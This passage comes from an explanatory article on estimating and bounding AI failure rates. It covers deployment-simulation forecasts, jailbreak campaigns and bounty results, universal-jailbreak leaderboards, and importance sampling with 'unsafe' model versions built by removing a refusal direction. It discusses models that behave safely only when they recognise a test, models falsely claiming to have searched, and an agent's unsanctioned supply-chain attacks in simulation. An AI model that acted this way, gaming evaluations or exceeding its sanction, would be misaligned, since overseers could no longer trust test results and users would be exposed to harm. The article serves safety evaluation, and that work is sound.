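The same problem can arise without any training. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on 520 prompts each and releases one that has no failures. If each version has a true failure rate of 0.6% and they fail independently, there is about a 20% chance that at least one will have no failures. Its 95% upper bound would be 0.57%, which is below the true rate. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so this error would occur about four times as often as it should.

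A developer can avoid both problems by setting some prompts aside until every decision about training and selection is final. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such prompts, and that developers report how much worse a model does on attack types kept out of its training.

### Two benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur also measured how closely two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She scored similarity in two ways, by shared words and by a neural network that compares the meanings of sentences. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries on both measures. By two statistical distances, however, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

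Kaur limits her conclusion to ordinary traffic. Benchmarks of harmful requests are meant to resemble what attackers send, and they could do so even if they are very different from everyday questions. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. No one can convert a similarity score of 0.06 into W, d or a either, so the comparison shows that a linking assumption is needed but doesn't supply one.

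### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce the gap by drawing test prompts from recent traffic. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. They take conversations users had with the previous model, pick a random user message in each, and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next response. GPT-5 Thinking grades the responses, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate in deployment. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real traffic the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

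They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions are part of the uncovered share in a bound on all of OpenAI's traffic.

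The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. The hard prompts were wrong in five cases that the simulation got right. Three of those concerned extremism, where no model failed on the hard prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as a wrong prediction. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct predictions to the simulation's 8.

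According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's median forecast of the rates was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors could be about ten times greater.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They revised the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that kept every rate the same as for the previous model, but it did not. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

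The simulation beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and selecting those categories afterwards disadvantages a forecast of no change. The simulation also had a better average score than estimates from the hard prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

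### The calculator-hacking forecast

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, we need the number of cases in the simulation. The appendix gives only rates and approximate sample sizes, so the count has to be inferred. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, and Williams and colleagues calculated each forecast as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of responses. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 therefore implies about three cases. For three cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound from the earlier table is 7.75/200,000, or 3.9 per 100,000.

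The observed rate, 35.2 per 100,000, was about nine times that bound. At that rate, the simulation should have produced about 70 cases, and the chance of three or fewer is practically zero. A higher confidence level would not have helped much, since even the 99.9% bound is only about 6.5 per 100,000.

The same calculation gives bounds for other categories. All figures are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | 95% upper bound | GPT-5.4, observed |
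|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 215 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 21 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 32 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 44 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 141 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 35.2 |

The observed rate exceeded the 95% bound in nine of the 20 categories, whereas valid bounds would be too low in about one. In three of the nine, the gap was small enough that chance variation in the observed rate could explain much of it. In the other six, the simulation must have differed from deployment in some way that affected the failure rate.

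Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. Because these prompts matched the deployment traffic, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had generated responses with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

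So the input x in the linking formulas must include everything that affects the response, such as system instructions and the results that tools return. A developer who compared only the prompts could have found a close match and still trusted the bound of 3.9.

Tools are especially difficult to reproduce because files and websites change, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator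 had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the 0.003% threshold means

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a rate of about 0.003%. To set this threshold, they assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would find any type with at least ten cases in the sample. They divided the 5% error allowance equally, giving 0.5% to each type. The threshold θ is then the lowest rate at which the chance of fewer than ten cases is at most 0.5%:

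P(fewer than 10 cases in N responses at rate θ) ≤ 0.05/10

This requires an average of 20 cases. With N at about 700,000, θ is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, so the arithmetic is correct. If a single case were enough to recognise a new type, the numerator would be ln 200, or 5.3, and the threshold would fall to 0.0008%.

The 700,000 conversations came from the period after release. The simulation before release used about 200,000 conversations, for which the same rule gives a threshold of 0.01%. In a billion responses, that threshold corresponds to about 100,000 cases, compared with about 29,000 for the threshold from the larger sample.

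The assumption that the audit can recognise a new type matters more than the arithmetic. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, but the only evidence that it can find one comes from a simulation of GPT-5.1, where it would have detected calculator hacking, a relatively common behaviour in that model. If the audit had only a 50% chance of recognising a subtler type after ten cases, the 95% confidence would not hold.

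### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

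*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside tester could use 11 as a rough substitute for W. After 100,000 responses to WildChat prompts with no failures, the 95% bound is 0.003%, and multiplying by 11 gives 0.033%. But the factor comes from behaviours common enough to measure, and rarer ones may depend more on prompts that WildChat lacks.

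About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agents and tools as in other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across eight kinds of misalignment, including those six, so they probably used different measures. Either way, old chats contain few of the situations in which a modern agent can fail.

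### Models that recognise tests

A test can also differ from deployment because the model can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. Williams and colleagues report the shares that it classified as evaluations:

| Source | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
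| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The model relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test and might do anything otherwise. Conversations that look real make up about 95% of deployment traffic but only 0.01% of the tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's aims), so W is at least 9,500 for those tests. If every prompt in a clean test looked like a test, the test would miss about 95% of deployment traffic, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 95%.

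This is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and may not change its behaviour if it does. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% of real conversations. Graders also judged that these thoughts affected its decisions far more often in the tests than in real use.

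The model mentioned being tested in 0.007% of simulated conversations, less than half the rate in real ones. A reply on a forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that these were less common in the simulation. A similar overall rate of suspicion does not show that the model is equally trusting in the few conversations where it could do serious harm.

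### Drift after release

Even a test that matches today's traffic becomes less representative as people find new uses for the model and the developer adds tools. This especially affects replayed conversations, because they come from users of an older model and contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. OpenAI warns that its results do not show how the method would perform if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

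Ordinary traffic varies too. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates while each model was in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Updates to the system instructions may explain some of this variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study end on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the period used to check the GPT-5.4 forecasts. More recent conversations might have given better forecasts, but sampling from a shorter period yields fewer conversations and can miss seasonal patterns such as exams.

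The check covered only the second and third weeks after release. A developer who wants a bound for later traffic has to keep sampling. If people grade 10,000 random responses every week and find no failures, each week's failure rate has an upper bound of 0.03%. Ten such weeks give a bound of 0.003% on the average rate, but the rate in any one week could still have been as high as 0.03%. Neither bound applies to the eleventh week unless its traffic resembles that of the first ten.

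## When users search for failures

Ordinary users run into a model's failures by accident, but some people look for them on purpose. The average failure rate can be a very poor guide to how often those people will succeed.

Suppose models A and B both have an average-case failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful response on every prompt, while model B always gives a harmful response to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others. If a tester sends each model 10,000 randomly drawn prompts, once each, both have a 37% chance of producing no failures, and the probability of any other number of failures is also the same for both.

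An attacker gains nothing by choosing prompts carefully for model A, because every prompt is equally unlikely to produce a harmful response. With model B, an attacker who finds a bad prompt can get a harmful response every time. The worst-case failure rate is the highest elicitation probability of any prompt an attacker could use, so it is 1 in 10,000 for model A and 100% for model B.

If the test records a failure, the tester can tell the models apart by resending the failing prompt a few times. Model B will fail every time, and model A almost certainly won't fail again. The tester can't do this after a clean test because there is no failing prompt to resend.

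### Why random tests cannot bound the worst case

After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is 3 in 10,000. This also limits how common bad prompts can be, because if more than 6 in 10,000 prompts failed at least half the time, the average would be above the bound. But an attacker needs only one bad prompt, and the test doesn't limit how often the worst one fails.

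Suppose a model always fails on one prompt out of a trillion equally likely ones, and never on the rest. A random test of 10,000 prompts will almost always find no failures, as will 99.7% of tests with 3 billion prompts. Any rule that gave a worst-case bound below 100% from those results would be wrong nearly every time for this model. Therefore, 100% is the only worst-case bound that random testing can guarantee for every model. A lower bound requires an assumption about how elicitation probabilities vary between prompts, such as those used in extreme-value forecasts.

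### Success over many attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a success rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Jones and colleagues give the example of an attack that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in deployment. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a test of 5,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of revealing it.

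The upper bound from a clean test of n trials also limits an attacker's chance of success if the attacker's attempts are independent and come from the test distribution. With 95% confidence, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/n). This limit is 95% for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester ran trials, and 26% for one who makes a tenth as many. To keep it below 5%, the tester needs about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

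Dependence between attempts can reduce the attacker's chances. An attacker who sends one random prompt to model B 10,000 times still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, because each prompt either always works or never does. The earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that real requests also differ a lot in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. If every answer had the 1.6% chance of harm seen with single answers, practically all the requests would have succeeded at least once in 10,000 answers. Only 74% did, although the 1.6% and 74% figures come from different sampling settings.

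Learning from earlier attempts raises an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt and learns enough from each hundred attempts to double that chance for the next hundred. The probability of at least one success is 27% after 500 attempts, compared with 4.9% without learning. After 1,000 attempts, it is above 99.9%, compared with 9.5%.

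Sharing successful prompts matters most for model B. If 1,000 people each try ten random prompts on either model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful response. Posting the successful prompt online doesn't help anyone using model A, because it is no more likely to work again than any other prompt. If the model is B, the prompt works for all 1,000 people on their next attempt.

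Developers can also make later attempts harder. OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. If a developer closed each account after 100 suspicious attempts, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 success rate would have about a 1% chance of working from any one account, although an attacker could open more accounts.

Published averages usually don't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that was not refused counts as a success for the attacker, a single attempt succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 41% against Sol. If all requests were equally likely to succeed on each attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed 36% of the time against Astra and 93% against Sol. If some requests always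 succeeded and the others never did, five attempts would do no better than one. Reporting the share of requests that succeed within one, five and 100 attempts would show which case is closer to the truth.

In an early AISI test, four language models responded harmfully in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers performed the same attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If one success in five was enough to count, an attack that succeeds on 37% of single attempts would reach 90%.

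### What an unsuccessful campaign shows

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because skilled attackers adjust each attempt to the last response. Suppose an expert sends 100 prompts in one campaign and none succeeds. Counting the prompts as 100 independent trials would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the chance that a prompt succeeds. Counting them as one trial gives a bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Five independent unsuccessful campaigns lower that bound only to 45%.

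Kaur gets more out of a few campaigns by comparing two hypotheses, as she does for clean benchmark results. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

She measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The last column of the table assumes that the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the campaign.

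| q₁ | q₀ | Unsuccessful campaigns | Evidence | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 bits | 50% |

All four rows have the same success rate against unsafe models. In the last row, the campaign is just as likely to succeed against an acceptable model, so failing to break a model is no evidence that it is safe. In the first row, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, assuming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for unsafe models and 1 in 2,000 for acceptable ones.

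Kaur chose these values for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate q₁, a tester has to run whole campaigns against a model known to be unsafe. If nine of ten campaigns succeed, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. With q₀ at 0.1, an unsuccessful campaign might then divide the odds by as little as 2.3, rather than 9.

Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate, because it depends on how the campaign performs against a model that is acceptable. A tester who can show only that q₀ is at most 0.5 can use 0.5 as a cautious estimate. If q₁ is 0.9, an unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds by 5.

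The target may also behave differently from the known unsafe model. If the target recognises the test and hides its ability, q₁ could be 0.9 on the known model but only 0.5 on the target. With q₀ at 0.1, an unsuccessful campaign would then divide the odds by just 1.8.

### The same attacks on four models

A recent test shows what a comparison with breakable models can add. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, describes it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers tried the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They generated 1,000 by random search and built the other 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, gives the counts:

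| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The successes on Grok and Gemini show that these attacks can break a leading model, so the zeros are strong evidence that Fable 5 and Sol resist them much better. But FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety". After 1,000 random attacks with no successes, the upper bound on the share of attacks that work is 0.3%. FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks, so if the 1,000 were a uniform random sample of these, about 300,000 could still work.

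The success rate of random attacks is also a poor guide to what an expert could do. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses and are often stronger.

The zeros also depend on the automatic grader. In a preliminary check, it missed 21 of the 61 biological responses that people had labelled as successful attacks. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of biological requests would score about 59%, too low to count as universal.

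### A bounty programme and later tests

Anthropic has repeatedly invited people to attack its classifiers, which check users' messages and the model's responses for dangerous content. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme and a public demonstration, and a 2026 Anthropic post covers tests of a newer system. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in the bounty programme, or all eight in the demonstration.

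| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month bounty on a prototype, reported in February 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demonstration of an updated version, 3–10 February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 1 |
| Tests of the newer system, reported in 2026 | over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | 0 |

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration. Four participants later did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The count of 339 participants equals the number who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who tried and failed.

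The success in the demonstration doesn't show that the updated version was weaker than the prototype. If people find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, testers will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. They would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time, which makes the newest result less impressive. To show with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than 3,700 hours on average, testers would need about 11,000 hours without success.

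These calculations treat every hour as equally productive, although participants differ in skill and learn as they go. The rate of one in 3,700 hours is also based on a single success. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants in the demonstration whether their answers were good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, but in normal use it could update them after spotting an attack.

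The tests of the newer system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which Anthropic reports as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.024 per thousand, nearly five times as high. Neither rate would apply to an attacker who already knew about the vulnerability.

### AISI's recent findings

AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to break. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that attacks models to test them, reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, likewise found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

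In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

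FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. The difference may be due to OpenAI's updates or to FAR.AI's methods, which excluded attacks that adapt to the target. Either way, a clean result from one set of attacks did not mean that no expert team had broken the model.

Six hours is also the result of a single campaign. If the team was equally likely to succeed at any moment, the average time needed has a 95% lower bound of about 2 hours and a 95% upper bound of about 117 hours. Outsiders may need longer, because developers sometimes give AISI special access. For earlier tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and models with some protections removed, and let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors.

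The number of attempts matters when interpreting AISI's finding that every model is vulnerable. The business publication Raconteur reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4%. Spread evenly, the attempts come to about 82,000 per model. Over that many independent attempts, even a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each one would have a 99.97% chance of failing at least once.

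### Which measure suits which threat

If every well-tested model can be broken, the worst-case rate is close to 100% for all of them and can't show which is safer for ordinary users, but the average rate can. Models A and B would each give about 100,000 harmful responses in a billion if nobody searched for failures. Agents can also cause harm that no user asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that uses an agent needs to know how often such failures occur in its normal work.

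The average failure rate on ordinary traffic is not enough to predict harm when even a small share of users are attackers. If one message in 10,000 comes from someone who knows a bad prompt for model B, the model's harmful responses roughly double from 100,000 per billion. If the share is 1%, they rise to about 10 million per billion. Model A's total stays the same in both cases.

| Threat | Suitable measure |
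|---|---|
| Ordinary users meet a failure by accident | Average failure rate in deployment, with an upper bound |
| A casual attacker makes a few attempts | Share of harmful requests that succeed within that number of attempts |
| A skilled attacker runs a long campaign | Chance that the campaign succeeds, or the time and money it takes |
| People share attacks that work | Chance that anyone finds a reusable attack, and how many requests it works on |

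FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the third kind of threat in dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak with its tools cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses random search.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded with the support of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating shared attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system scores how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to use. For example, a bad prompt for model B could be very hard to find but trivial to use. The draft also scores the range of tasks the jailbreak works on and how much it adds to what attackers can already do. This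 last score matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating even if anyone can find it.

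## Estimating rare rates by making failures more common

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in a million to within about 20%, a tester needs roughly 25 failures, which takes about 25 million responses. Importance sampling can produce an estimate from far fewer responses by drawing them from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each failure to correct for the alteration.

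### How the weights work

Suppose a model answers one particular prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times. An altered version gives each of the same harmful answers 1,000 times as often, so 10% of its responses are harmful. The weight of an answer x is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q(x) is the probability that the altered version does. Here every harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000, and harmless answers count as zero. If the tester draws 1,000 responses from the altered version and 100 are harmful, the weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives the estimate, 1 in 10,000.

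The tester can calculate these weights because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In this example, the standard error of the estimate is about 9.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million responses to be as precise. The saving is this large because all the harmful answers have the same weight. In practice, an altered model raises the rates of some kinds of failure more than others, so the weights differ.

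Suppose the model gives dangerous instructions plainly in 2 of every 100,000 responses and hides them in a story in another 8. The table compares four ways of drawing 1,000 responses.

| Sampler | Plain instructions | Instructions in a story | Usual estimate, per 100,000 | Standard error, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.002% | 0.008% | 0, in 90% of tests | 316% |
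| Raises both equally | 2% | 8% | about 10 | 9.5% |
| Raises one, lowers the other | 10% | 0.0008% | about 2, in 99% of tests | 894% |
| Raises one, never gives the other | 10% | 0% | about 2, in every test | Does not approach the true rate |

With the third sampler, a harmful story has a weight of 10. Fewer than 1% of tests contain one, and their estimates are about 100 times too high. The other tests give a fifth of the true rate. The average over all tests is correct, so the estimate is unbiased, but a tester who runs one test will almost certainly get a figure far too low. The tester could not detect the problem from the data, because the test would contain about 100 plain failures with equal weights, and the usual formula would give an estimate of 2.0 per 100,000 with a standard error of 0.2.

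Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, produced this kind of error deliberately. They built samplers to find toxic stories from a small model, then widened the definition to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. One sampler's estimate was within about 3% of the true rate under the first definition, but under the second it was 12.1 per 100,000, less than half the true rate. A developer who changes the definition can build a new sampler, but cannot build one for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

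### Single tokens and random inputs

Much of the current work on language models builds on Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They studied a simplified problem in which a model reads a random string of tokens and always chooses its most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the input. The model fails if it chooses one particular token.

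They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose target tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Direct sampling would usually find no failures in that many runs.

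Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One increased the probability of input tokens that made the target output more likely, treating each position separately. The other changed an input one token at a time, favouring changes that made the target output more likely. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

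Both methods must find inputs that cause the failure, and when this is too difficult, they are likely to give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton also tested methods that need no failing input. The better of these splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

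The scores make all these methods look somewhat more usable than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true rates they knew. A developer estimating an unknown rate may have no examples with known rates to calibrate with.

### Unsafe versions of chat models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from chat models. They fixed the prompt and let the answer vary, so they were estimating elicitation probabilities. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B on the same 313 harmful requests.

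An unsafe version of each model was built by removing, while the model writes, part of a direction in its activations associated with refusing. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. Removing part of it makes the model refuse less often. Removing more of it produced more harmful answers, but those answers were less like the original model's.

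Two techniques keep the unsafe version close to the original model. One mixes the two models' next-token probabilities. The other has the unsafe version write only the opening of the answer and the original write the rest, which works because a model that has begun to comply often continues.

The ideal sampler would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as they occur among the original model's harmful answers. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing how the original model fails, so Angell and colleagues tried many settings on a tenth of the requests. For each target model, they chose the settings they estimated were closest to the ideal and used them for every request.

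They report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. They also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, using two models and 20 leading questions for each fault. The method worked for both, with the greatest advantage for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

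The main check compared 1,000 samples from the unsafe version with 10,000 direct samples for each request. Most estimates agreed well, but Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Among requests with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this removes about 37%, and the direct estimates for the rest average 1.6 in 10,000. Leaving out these requests also hides some clear errors, such as an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a request with no failures in 10,000 direct samples.

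The lowest estimates are too small to check this way. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate is 5 in a trillion. The true rate may be that low, or the unsafe version may have missed the main way Phi-4 answers that request harmfully.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking variations of each of 309 requests, without trying to get round refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests supported the general finding, with 11% of the original wordings producing at least one harmful answer in 100, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for very similar prompts.

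### Later tests and alternatives

Liu and colleagues reran the method on the toxic-story task with 14,336 samples per run. Although 45% of the samples were toxic, the published spread between runs implies that direct sampling would have needed only about 60% as many samples for the same precision. Even when failures are frequent, the estimate can be imprecise if their weights are very uneven.

This is limited evidence against the original claim, because it comes from a small story-writing model. The rerun also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but it used a sampler that hardly changed the model. For disinformation, 2.3% of the sampler's outputs were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the original model's. Better settings might have improved the method's results.

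Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model itself to produce the failure. They penalise changes that move it too far from the original or make the weights unstable. The method needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a score that shows which small changes to the model bring it closer to producing the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated rates, some as low as 1 in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

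For the rarest events in one group, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over direct sampling, after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI research company Goodfire, blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses. They measure how often each of several blends complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. Suppose a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time, and one with 60% complies 1% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through these points reaches 1 in 10,000 at the original model. But if the line became half as steep after 60%, the true rate would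 be 1 in 1,000.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen never answered in 100 attempts, and tried to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000. Their method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. However, the score depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would score just as well. They also found their method better than importance sampling, but their importance sampling used the fully unsafe version, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep it close to the original.

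### Reaching a failure in stages

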